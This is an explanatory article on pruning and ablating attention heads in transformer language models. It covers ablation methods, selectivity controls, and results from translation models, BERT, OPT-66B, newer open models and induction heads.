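# Removing specific skills from transformers by pruning attention heads

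## Attention heads and what it means to remove one

Head pruning is the removal of individual attention heads from a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all large language models. An attention head is a small unit that gathers information from earlier in a text, and a model has from about a hundred to a few thousand of them. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 144, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024. Engineers first pruned heads to make models smaller and faster. Researchers now also switch off a chosen handful of heads to check whether one skill, such as arithmetic, disappears while the others stay. The results are hard to judge, partly because "removing a head" can mean several different operations, and partly because a falling score is easy to misread.

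### Inside a transformer block

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any point the vector is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last block, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

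A feed-forward layer processes each position in the text separately, so only attention moves information between positions. When a model continues "The capital of France is", it can use the word "France" at "is" only if some head has moved information from that word forward. In-context learning, a model's use of earlier text in the prompt to predict or perform better with no change to its weights, also depends on attention. To learn a task from three solved examples, a model must move information from the examples to the final position through its heads, which is why so many removal experiments concern this ability.

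Write $x_j$ for the residual-stream vector at position $j$. Head $h$ has four weight matrices. At position $i$ it computes a query $q_i = W_Q^h x_i$, and for each position $j$ up to $i$ a key $k_j = W_K^h x_j$ and a value $W_V^h x_j$. Then

$$A^h_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_h(x)_i = W_O^h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_V^h x_j ,$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the raw match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The queries and keys settle where the information comes from. The value and output matrices settle what the head moves and in what form it arrives.

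The layer's output is the sum over its $H$ heads. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a gate in front of each term:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(x)_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h\, \mathrm{head}_h(x)_i , \qquad \xi_h \in \{0, 1\}.$$

With every gate at 1, this is the original model. Removing head $h$ means setting $\xi_h = 0$, which deletes its term and leaves the other heads in that layer unchanged. Later layers can still behave differently because their input has changed.

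Software rarely computes the sum directly. It joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix, which gives the same result. The gate has to act before that multiplication, which mixes the heads together. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after the multiplication. On GPT-2 small, the per-head effects from the faulty and correct versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

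### Heads that share keys and values

The formula gives each head its own four matrices, but most current models depart from this. During generation, a model reloads the keys and values of all earlier tokens from memory at every step, which slows it down. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced grouped-query attention to reduce this reloading. Every head keeps its own query, but the heads in a group share a single set of keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, so four query heads share each set (*QK-Wanda*, 2026). LLM Architecture Gallery's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists this design or a close relative in 96 of 138 models, and classic attention, with separate keys and values for each head, in only 4.

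In a model whose query heads share keys and values, "a head" usually means a query head. Setting its gate to 0 removes one attention pattern and one output, but the shared keys and values stay. In Llama 3.1 8B, three other heads still use them. *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (Ameen and Vadera, 2026) therefore counts only the query and output weights as removed, about half as many as for a classic head with its own keys and values.

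Pruning methods differ in how they handle the key and value weights that a group of query heads shares. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) deletes these weights only after every query head in the group has been removed, whereas *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes a key-value head along with all its query heads, which would mean four query heads at a time in Llama 3.1 8B. Counts of "heads removed" may therefore not be comparable between papers. The grouping may also matter for skills. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, sometimes found several heads for the same skill inside one group, and they suggest that these heads use the same keys and values in parallel.

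### What goes in the head's place

Ablation switches off a head while the model runs, to measure what the head contributes. The weights stay on disk, and the experimenter can switch the head back on. Pruning removes the head permanently. Without retraining, pruning a head gives the same outputs as zeroing it, but zeroing alone saves no memory.

If a model is retrained while heads are being removed, the remaining weights can adapt. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) gave each head a learnable gate and kept training the model as the gates closed. A skill that survives this process may have moved to other parts of the network. Ablation without retraining leaves the remaining weights unchanged, so it tests the model as it was originally trained.

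A closed gate replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation instead replaces it with the head's average output over some reference text, and resampling ablation replaces it with the head's output on another, randomly chosen input.

The choice of replacement value matters because zero may be far from a head's usual output. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it always contributes some blend of value vectors, and that blend can be nearly the same at every position, whatever the text. Later layers were trained with this constant vector present, so removing it gives them inputs unlike those in training. They can then make errors even though the vector carried no information about the text, in which case the measured drop in performance overstates what the head did.

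Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of ablating a component, deletion (the information is gone) and spoofing (the replacement misleads later layers). To measure spoofing, they replaced the component's output with the constant that does the least harm. This constant doesn't depend on the input, so it deletes as much information as zero does, and any extra damage from zero must be spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which Mary gives something to John and the model has to supply "John". For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% of the loss that zero ablation caused and 33.0% of the loss that mean ablation caused. On this one task in one small model, most of the damage from zero ablation was therefore spoofing.

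Mean ablation has the opposite weakness because it can hide a head's contribution. As *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains, the average still supplies whatever the reference texts have in common, so it disrupts later layers less. Suppose the reference texts are all sums, and a head's output mainly marks the prompt as arithmetic. The head's average output also marks the prompt as arithmetic, so substituting it changes little and the head appears to do nothing.

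Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared the methods directly on three text models and one image model. They ablated single numbers within the heads' outputs, before the output matrix, and not whole heads. They picked these at random in steps of 10% and repeated the procedure with three random seeds. Besides the usual replacements they tried each number's most common value, which they call peak ablation. With half of the numbers ablated, accuracy (in %) came out as follows:

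| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT Base (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Value from a random input | 26.0 | 27.0 | 18.6 | 39.3 |

Zero and mean ablation give similar results, and in OPT the difference between them is smaller than the variation across seeds. Pochinkov and colleagues attribute this to most of the replaced values being centred on zero anyway. Resampling did by far the worst at this level, but the random inputs in the table were strings of random characters or random pixels. The result is therefore weak evidence about resampling from ordinary sentences similar to the prompt, which is the usual method in studies of a specific task. The similarity between zero and mean ablation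 also doesn't contradict Li and Janson, who studied whole components on a narrow task. A few heads with unusual means can matter a great deal on such a task but have no noticeable effect when a random half of everything is ablated.

### Telling selective removal from general damage

Suppose the ablation itself is sound and the target score falls. For the removal to count as selective, other skills have to hold up. Writing $\Delta_T(S)$ for the fall on task $T$ when the set of heads $S$ is off, one can define selectivity against $m$ control tasks as

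$$\mathrm{Sel}(S) = \Delta_{\text{target}}(S) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \Delta_{k}(S).$$

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to single heads. The target task is to copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. Two of the control tasks keep the record in the prompt, but the model has to give the record's category in one and say what "IP" stands for in the other. The third omits the record and has the model work out a sum. The first two controls are more useful than the third because they are closer to the target task, so they can reveal a head that responds to records or technical vocabulary in general.

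A control task must also be one on which the model's score can drop. GPT-2 small scores 0.0% on the simple additions that Huang used as a control, so its accuracy could not show whether an ablation had harmed arithmetic. The probability the model gives to the right answer still changes, and Huang used the logarithm of that probability.

Another control is to switch off the same number of randomly chosen heads, many times over, to see how much damage any removal of that size does. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones makes the comparison stricter. Huang chose five heads on one half of a word-copying dataset and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, against 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. These heads clearly mattered, but it is much less clear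 that they mattered for copying in particular. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139, a gap that random sets matched or beat about 8% of the time. In a larger rerun the gap shrank to 0.056, which random sets matched or beat 27% of the time. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the selected heads did pass this test. A paper that shows only that its chosen heads matter more than random ones has therefore not shown that they are specific to one skill.

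Repeating the measurement on a second dataset for the same skill helps, because heads identified with a single multiple-choice maths test may have more to do with choosing an answer letter than with maths.

The best evidence that pruning removes a specific skill is a double dissociation, an idea from the study of brain injuries. If removing one set of heads ruins arithmetic but not rhyming, arithmetic may just be more vulnerable to any damage. If removing a different set then ruins rhyming but not arithmetic, a difference in vulnerability can't explain both results.

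In an example with invented numbers, two models start with identical scores. In each, a researcher switches off ten heads chosen for arithmetic, then ten chosen at random.

| Task (accuracy, %; invented) | Both models intact | Model A, chosen heads off | Model A, random heads off | Model B, chosen heads off | Model B, random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 80 | 40 | 78 | 40 | 77 |
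| Arithmetic, second dataset | 70 | 36 | 69 | 34 | 68 |
| Reading comprehension | 75 | 73 | 74 | 40 | 73 |
| Coding | 60 | 57 | 59 | 22 | 58 |
| Rhyming | 50 | 49 | 50 | 18 | 49 |

Removing the chosen heads lowers arithmetic scores by 40 points in both models. The second dataset shows the same effect, and removing random heads changes almost nothing. But scores on the three other skills fall by an average of 2 points in model A and 35 in model B, so selectivity, the arithmetic loss minus that average, is 38 in A and 5 in B. The ten heads removed from model B support something that nearly every task depends on, but they would have looked specific to arithmetic if only arithmetic had been tested.

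Real models sometimes behave like model B. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, took a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and zeroed roughly five to ten heads that they had traced on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. The model's scores on three mathematics competitions and a science test, the highest of which had been 66.2, all fell to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter version, ablating TriviaQA heads lowered no score by more than 2.4 points, and two of the four scores rose.

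### Necessary and sufficient

A large, selective drop in performance shows that the intact model needed those heads, but not where the skill is located. For example, a model might answer "17 + 25 =" in two steps. A head brings the 17 forward to the last position, and a feed-forward layer there does the addition. Ablating the head makes arithmetic collapse because the feed-forward layer no longer receives one operand, even though the weights that do the addition are unchanged.

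To test whether a set of heads is sufficient for a skill, researchers keep the set and ablate all the other heads. Bair and colleagues tried this in preliminary runs with the heads they had found for particular skills. Performance was poor, so they describe those heads as necessary but not sufficient. A set can also be largely sufficient without being necessary. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports such a set in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With all other heads zeroed, the model retained about 70% of its full accuracy, while zeroing the set itself lowered accuracy by only 5.6%.

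A small fall in performance is also weak evidence that a head does nothing. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that when two heads do the same work, removing either one barely affects performance, but removing both does serious harm. Later layers can also make up part of a loss within the same run, which is called self-repair, so removing a single head can understate its contribution as well as overstate it.

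## How many heads translation models, BERT and OPT-66B can lose

The first large head-removal experiments studied model size, not where a model keeps a skill. In 2019 two groups working on machine translation asked how many heads a trained model needs, and in 2022 a third group asked the same about a language model with 66 billion parameters. All three found that they could remove many heads with little loss in performance. The models are old, but researchers still use the experiments' methods for ranking and gating heads, and papers on single skills still cite the results as background.

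### Removing one head, then all but one

Michel and colleagues worked with two models. The first translates English into French, with an encoder that reads the English sentence and a decoder that writes the French one. It uses three kinds of attention: within the English sentence, within the French text written so far, and from the French text back to the English (encoder-decoder attention). Each kind has six layers of 16 heads, for a total of 288 heads. The second model is BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads a whole text at once and is mostly used to classify it. BERT has 144 heads, and Michel and colleagues trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

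BLEU scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 based on how many words and short phrases it shares with a human translation. The intact translation model scored 36.05. Zeroing its 96 encoder heads one at a time changed the score significantly (p < 0.01) in only 8 cases, 4 of which were improvements. The largest loss was 0.53 points and the largest gain was 0.24. Most of BERT's heads made just as little difference when zeroed individually.

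A head that seems useless in this test may have no effect, or another head may have the same effect. Michel and colleagues therefore zeroed all but one head in a layer, tried keeping each head in turn, and reported the best result. BERT's accuracy didn't change significantly in any layer, and the largest drop was 0.96 percentage points. Most layers of the translation model also needed only one head, but keeping only one in the last layer of encoder-decoder attention lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

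A reviewer of Michel and colleagues' paper for the NeurIPS conference objected that they had picked the surviving head by looking at the test set, and had reduced only one layer at a time. The first complaint is about selection bias. The best of 16 candidates on a given test is partly the luckiest one, so its score on that test is too flattering. In response, they chose the survivor on the 2013 translation test set and measured BLEU on the 2014 one:

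| Layer | Encoder self-attention | Encoder-decoder attention | Decoder self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| 2 | −0.57 | +0.09 | −0.13 |
| 3 | −0.45 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.31 |
| 5 | −0.32 | −2.75 | −0.66 |
| 6 | −0.67 | −18.89 | −0.03 |

Half of the 18 layers now showed a significant loss, though usually a small one, and the last encoder-decoder layer did even worse than before. BERT passed the same kind of check in all 12 layers. The reviewer called the added experiments "very comforting" and adjusted the paper's score. The second complaint still holds, because a model that can lose 15 heads in any one layer may not be able to lose that many in every layer at once.

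Michel and colleagues also repeated the single-head removals on a second dataset for each task, with text from a different domain. The effects on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads that mattered most on one tended to matter most on the other. They call these heads "universally" important. Because the task stayed the same, the result shows that the ranking of heads is similar on different text, but it doesn't show whether the same heads serve different skills.

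### Ranking heads by gradient

To prune across the whole model, Michel and colleagues needed a ranking of all its heads, because trying every combination is out of the question. They asked how fast the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes as the gate $\xi_h$ on head $h$ begins to close. To a first approximation,

$$\mathcal{L}(\xi_h = 0) \approx \mathcal{L}(\xi_h = 1) - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h},$$

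so the derivative estimates the damage from removing the head without actually removing it. The gate multiplies the head's output at every position $i$, and the chain rule turns the derivative into a sum of products. Averaging its absolute value over many texts $x$ gives the importance score:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \sum_i \mathrm{head}_h(x)_i \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \mathrm{head}_h(x)_i} \right| .$$

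A head scores high if it writes a large vector in a direction to which the loss is sensitive. The score averages absolute values, because otherwise a head that lowers the loss by 0.4 on half the sentences and raises it by 0.4 on the rest would score zero. It therefore doesn't show whether a head helps or hurts. Scoring every head takes one forward and one backward pass over the data. Michel and colleagues then rescaled the scores within each layer.

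The score measures the slope while the gate is fully open and every other head is in place. If two heads do the same work, closing either gate a little may change almost nothing, so both can rank low and a pruning run can remove both, even if the model needs one of them.

Michel and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked heads in steps of 10%, without retraining. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40%, roughly 58 heads in each case, before quality noticeably suffered. Beyond those points, performance fell sharply. The limit also depended on the task. Among versions of BERT trained for other tasks, those for judging grammar and spotting paraphrases could lose 50% of their heads, and the one for classifying the sentiment of film reviews could lose 60%. Ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone worked less well than the gradient score,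 even though the measured effect is exact for a single head.

Encoder-decoder attention was again the most sensitive to pruning. Removing more than 60% of its heads ruined the translations, whereas self-attention in either the encoder or the decoder could lose 80% of its heads and leave a BLEU score of around 30. Deleting half of BERT's heads made it only modestly faster, by 17.5% on large batches and about 2% on single examples.

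The redundancy develops during training. In a smaller German-to-English model, Michel and colleagues repeated the pruning throughout training. After the first or second pass over the data, quality fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, as if all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of heads while the model kept 85–90% of its score.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how this could happen. It studies a single attention layer that has to find the one token in a sequence that carries a signal, where the signal combines several hidden directions. Early in training, all the heads move towards the average direction. They separate later and pick up the remaining directions one after another, but some heads stay redundant. These keep adding noise because ordinary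 softmax weights must sum to 1, which prevents a head from switching off. The theory covers one layer on synthetic data, with the heads' outputs averaged, so it offers a possible mechanism but doesn't predict how many heads BERT can lose.

### Letting training close the gates

Voita and colleagues first studied what the important heads do in models that translated English into Russian, German and French. The models had eight heads per layer and 48 in the encoder. The researchers ranked the heads using layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's top prediction and works backwards through the network, giving each part credit in proportion to its contribution. In every layer, a few heads received most of the credit.

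Many of the highly ranked heads had recognizable attention patterns. Positional heads attend to a neighbouring token, putting their highest weight on the same relative position, such as one token back, at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads link grammatically related words. In the English-to-Russian model trained on film subtitles, the best head for direct objects put its highest weight on the object's verb 84% of the time. Always guessing the most common distance between object and verb would be correct 46% of the time. In the first layer of every model, one head attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

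A head can have a distinctive attention pattern even if the model doesn't depend on it. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports an example from Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model. Removing the 32 heads that best matched a "novelty" pattern lowered accuracy on a pattern-completion task only from 42.5% to 39.5%. Removing heads with high attribution scores for a given task hurt performance sharply. Voita and colleagues also could not rely on attention patterns alone, so they tested the heads by pruning them.

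They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$, a single learned number that doesn't depend on the sentence. Ideally, training would minimize the translation loss plus a penalty proportional to the number of nonzero gates, known as the L0 norm. But each gate adds 0 to this norm when it is zero and 1 at any other value, so the norm gives gradient descent no useful gradient.

The way round this is to make each gate random during training. For every batch, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 from a smooth distribution, stretches the range slightly past both ends, and clips whatever falls outside back to exactly 0 or exactly 1. The result is called the Hard Concrete distribution. A gate now has some probability of being fully closed, and this probability changes smoothly with a learned parameter $\phi_i$. The expected number of open gates is therefore smooth too, and gradient descent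 can reduce it. Over $h$ heads it is

$$L_C(\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0 \mid \phi_i)\bigr), \qquad L(\theta, \phi) = L_{\text{xent}}(\theta, \phi) + \lambda L_C(\phi).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ordinary weights, $L_{\text{xent}}$ is the translation loss, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping a head. A head stays open only if it reduces the translation loss by more than the penalty it adds. Voita and colleagues added the gates to a fully trained model and continued training, raising $\lambda$ to keep fewer heads. Almost every gate ended up either nearly always open or nearly always closed, so they could then fix it at 1 or 0 and use the model normally.

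In the encoder experiments, the decoder was frozen so that it could not compensate for the pruned heads. Pruning 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the score on English-to-Russian news translation by 0.15 BLEU. On subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, pruning 44 heads lowered it by 0.25 BLEU.

The specialized heads survived pruning longest. With 17 encoder heads left, the subtitle model still had every function that Voita and colleagues had identified, and positional and syntactic heads were the last to disappear. As the number of heads fell, functions moved between heads, and some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well.

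### Why retraining permits deeper pruning

Removing 79% of the heads in one study and 20% in the other isn't a fair comparison, because Voita and colleagues' figure covers only the encoder, while Michel and colleagues also pruned the fragile encoder-decoder attention. When Voita and colleagues gated all 144 heads of their news model, the results were:

| Heads kept (encoder / decoder / encoder-decoder) | Total kept | BLEU, pruned from the trained model | BLEU, same layout trained from scratch |
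|---|---|---|---|
| 48 / 48 / 48 | 144 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| 14 / 31 / 30 | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 12 / 21 / 25 | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 8 / 13 / 15 | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 5 / 9 / 12 | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

Pruning removed almost half the heads without hurting performance, more than twice the share that Michel and colleagues could remove that way. The models and languages differ, but retraining also has clear advantages. Later layers can adjust to the unfamiliar inputs they receive after heads are removed, and the remaining heads can take over useful work, as the drift of functions shows. The gates also close while the other weights are changing, so the choice of heads reflects what the rest of the model can learn to do without them. A ranking computed once on the intact model cannot account for that learning.

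The last column of the table shows that a model trained from the start with only 26 heads came within 1.2 points of the full one. Part of the reason so many heads can be removed is that translation at this level doesn't need many.

*Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (Livertovsky, Somin and Singer, 2026) gives more direct evidence on retraining. Its method groups BERT's heads by how similarly they attend, keeps the most important head in each group, and then trains the pruned model for three more passes over the data. The paper compares this method with four others on a five-way sentiment task, with every method keeping the same number of heads. A large BERT pruned this way to about 15% of its heads scored 53.3%, compared with 56.8% for the full model. Another method, which trains weights and gates together, reached 52.2%. Two methods that don't update the weights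 after pruning fell to about 31%.

The methods also select different heads, so this alone doesn't prove that retraining made the difference. But even the two best methods kept largely different heads. In a representative run on the smaller BERT, each kept 26 of 144 heads, and only 11 of these were the same. When each kept 69, they shared 36, while two random draws would share about 33. Very different sets of heads can evidently support nearly the same accuracy once the weights have adapted, so if one pruning method keeps a head, that is poor evidence that the original model relied on it.

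### Seventy percent of the heads in OPT-66B

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied a far larger model, OPT-66B, without changing its weights. OPT-66B is Meta's open counterpart to GPT-3 and has 4,608 heads, 72 in each of its 64 layers. The team tested it on 14 English-language tasks, including science questions, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension, with zero, one or five solved examples in the prompt.

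Removing each of the 4,608 heads separately would have taken too long, so the researchers ranked the heads with the gradient score. There are only 64 feed-forward layers, so they measured the effect of removing each one directly. Then they removed heads or feed-forward layers in steps of 10%, least important first, using a separate ranking for each task and number of examples.

Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were removed. It was much more sensitive to removing feed-forward layers, where the limit was about 20% with no examples in the prompt and 10% with one or five. Removing 70% of the heads together with 20% of the feed-forward layers lowered average accuracy by 5 percentage points with no examples. Accuracy on a few tasks even improved when heads were removed, and later work removes heads deliberately to get this effect.

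The contrast between 70% of heads and 20% of feed-forward layers partly reflects the size of the pieces. One feed-forward layer of OPT-66B has as many parameters as 144 heads, and Bansal and colleagues could only keep or delete the whole layer. Removing only the least useful parts of each layer might have let them go beyond 20%. The gap is still large but narrower when measured in parameters, at about 15.7 billion for heads and 8.5 billion for feed-forward layers.

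The rankings of heads by importance correlated positively for every pair of tasks. COPA and Winogrande, two commonsense tasks, each correlated least with ReCoRD, a long reading-comprehension task, at 0.13. Yet of the top 30% of heads for ReCoRD, 71% were also in the top 30% for COPA and 76% were in the top 30% for Winogrande. Unrelated rankings would share about 30%. Some of the shared heads are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it.

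Rankings also transferred between tasks. Bansal and colleagues could remove half the heads using another task's ranking with almost no effect on accuracy on ReCoRD, COPA and Winogrande. They also averaged the rankings over the 14 tasks. On a mathematics test not used to make this average, pruning by it gave accuracy within one or two points of pruning by the test's own ranking. The average ranking worked less well on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage.

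This overlap makes selective removal less likely to work. Suppose someone removed the heads most important for COPA so that OPT-66B would lose that kind of commonsense reasoning but keep its reading comprehension. Most of those heads are also among the most important for ReCoRD, so both scores would probably fall and the selectivity would be small.

Bansal and colleagues always removed the least important heads first, so they did not run that experiment. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) ran it on four transformers that process video. Removing the top quarter of heads for recognizing actions also substantially lowered accuracy on the other video tasks. The top quarters for actions and for objects had 34 to 57 heads in common, depending on the model, compared with 24 expected by chance.

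OPT-66B could still have small sets of heads that matter for only one task. The top 30% of its heads is about 1,380 heads, and roughly a quarter of them, some 400, are not shared between ReCoRD and COPA. A set of ten heads needed only for COPA would easily fit among those, and comparing such large groups would not reveal it. One transfer result hints at such differences. When Bansal and colleagues removed 70% of the heads using ReCoRD's ranking, with no examples in the prompt, accuracy on COPA and Winogrande fell sharply, because some heads that were not needed for ReCoRD were needed for those tasks. With five examples in the prompt, the difference faded.

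### What the same experiments find on newer models

Recent pruning work without retraining gives lower limits, mostly because it measures more than multiple-choice accuracy. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, looked for dispensable heads in open models from 2024 and 2025. A head's attention weights have to add up to 1 even when no earlier token is useful, and many heads then put nearly all their weight on the special token that marks the start of the text. Sok and colleagues measured how much each head does this while the model begins to answer MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Zeroing a single head with a high score almost never changed MMLU accuracy. They then removed the 12.5% of heads with the highest scores, sparing the first and last layers:

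| Measure | Gemma 3 4B, before → after | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Qwen3 4B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight multiple-choice tests (%) | 64.8 → 64.1 | 67.3 → 66.9 | 64.9 → 64.3 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge (%) | 60.5 → 58.8 | 70.4 → 63.4 | 44.2 → 37.6 |
| HumanEval, writing short programs (%) | 34.8 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 32.9 | 75.0 → 54.3 |
| GSM8K, school maths problems (%) | 39.2 → 26.3 | 49.1 → 44.5 | 86.1 → 31.7 |
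| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 10.2 → 11.3 | 7.7 → 11.2 | 17.3 → 19.9 |

The pruned models scored almost as well as before on multiple-choice tests, but Qwen3 4B lost more than half of its score on GSM8K, a test of school maths. This may be because small errors can build up in GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution in which each step depends on the previous ones, rather than just favour the right option among a few. Another possibility is that some heads that do little at the start of an answer become useful further into a long solution.

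An experimenter could easily mistake this general damage for selective removal. Sok and colleagues chose the heads without reference to mathematics, but someone who used GSM8K as the target and the multiple-choice tests as controls would measure a selectivity of almost 54 points in Qwen3 4B and might conclude that these were "maths heads". The drops in programming and general knowledge are evidence against that conclusion. A control task has to be about as fragile as the target, so a multiple-choice test is usually a poor control for a skill that requires writing.

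Heads that attend to the start token aren't safe to remove in every layer, either. Bair and colleagues found a first-layer head in Llama 3.1 8B that attends overwhelmingly to this token and belongs to a small group whose removal damages many tasks. Sok and colleagues also found that some early heads in that model have high scores and matter for accuracy. Their rule works best in the deeper layers.

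Heavy head pruning looks even worse when measured by perplexity, which is a model's uncertainty about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* compares five ways of ranking heads on five models, again without retraining. A gradient score similar to the one Michel and colleagues introduced in 2019 came first in 8 of 15 comparisons. But even with this score, Llama 3 8B reached a perplexity of 11.1 with 12.5% of its heads removed, 17.7 with 25% and 47.9 with half.

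The same comparison includes a smaller relative of OPT-66B with 6.7 billion parameters. With 50% of its heads removed, its perplexity reached 152 under the best of the rankings that had a result at that level. A model ten times larger may well have more heads it can lose. But Bansal and colleagues measured only accuracy, so OPT-66B without 70% of its heads could write much worse text than its steady accuracy suggests.

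Engineers keep pruning heads because it can speed up work on long documents. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) explains that the computation needed to compare tokens with each other grows with the square of the text's length, while the computation in the feed-forward layers grows only in proportion to it. On long enough texts, attention therefore takes up most of the computation, and removing a small share of the model's parameters can save a lot of time. The paper prunes mainly in the higher layers, where it finds heads less important. *Prune, Update and Trim* removes a batch of heads and measures perplexity again before picking the next, so that it doesn't rely on a ranking that earlier removals have made out of date.

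A gentler option is to keep every head but limit how far back most of them can attend. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) stores the whole text only for "retrieval heads", the few that fetch relevant content from far back, and discards distant tokens for the others. Heads that mostly use nearby words can still do so.

Work on specialization has moved from grammar to more abstract functions. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) describes heads that pick out the items in a list that meet a condition. Fewer than 2% of the model's heads do this, and blocking them caused a large drop on selection tasks. To block a head, the experimenters let the last token attend only to the start token instead of zeroing the head. This puts the head into roughly the idle state that Sok and colleagues describe. *Head Pursuit* (2025) finds heads that influence whether a model produces words from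 a narrow area such as colours or numbers. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) reports small sets of heads for eight functions, including recalling knowledge, calculation and logical reasoning, and compares masking them with masking random heads. That comparison alone can't show that a set serves only one of the eight functions.

Some tasks seem to share more important heads than others. *ALPS* (2025) ranked heads for general instructions, code and mathematics and compared the top 10% for each. The general and code heads overlapped considerably, perhaps because the code dataset contains many instructions in ordinary language. The mathematics heads were more distinct, though some heads ranked high for all three tasks. Mathematics may therefore be easier to remove selectively than coding, but confirming this would require removing the heads and testing the model.

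The effect of removing heads also depends on model size. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), removing heads that help distinguish the senses of ambiguous words did about 30 times more damage in a model with 14 million parameters than in one with 410 million. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, and some of them may do overlapping work. Removing one head from a large model would therefore be expected to have a weak effect even if the skill depends on attention.

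### Dispensable heads and single-skill heads

Even if most heads do little, the pruning results don't show that each of the others holds a skill, or that removing the right ones would remove that skill alone.

Suppose two models have 100 heads each, and every skill needs exactly 30. In the first model, reading, arithmetic and translation all use the same 30 heads. In the second, each uses a different 30. An engineer who prunes for one skill at a time, starting with the heads least important to it, can remove 70% of the heads from either model without hurting that skill, so the two pruning curves are identical. But removing the 30 arithmetic heads destroys all three skills in the first model and only arithmetic in the second.

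Bansal and colleagues' 70% is a result of this kind, because they pruned heads for each task using that task's own ranking. Only their comparisons between tasks are evidence of how OPT-66B divides its skills among its heads, and by those comparisons it is closer to the first model than to the second.

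## Removing induction heads from small language models

Some of the heads that mattered for many tasks in OPT-66B were induction heads. Researchers understand these heads in small models down to the weights, so they can predict that removing them should impair the use of repeated text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, using models small enough to ablate every head one at a time. They hypothesized that induction heads do much more than copy, and might account for most in-context learning in language models of any size.

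### How an induction head completes a repeated name

Take the text "Anna Petrov smiled, and Anna", with each word as one token. A good guess for the next token is "Petrov", but the model can only get that surname from the text. Two heads in different layers supply it:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. At "Petrov", it adds the information "the token before this one is Anna" to the residual stream.
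2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at the second "Anna" that matches any position preceded by "Anna". The key at "Petrov" now contains that information, so the head puts most of its attention there.
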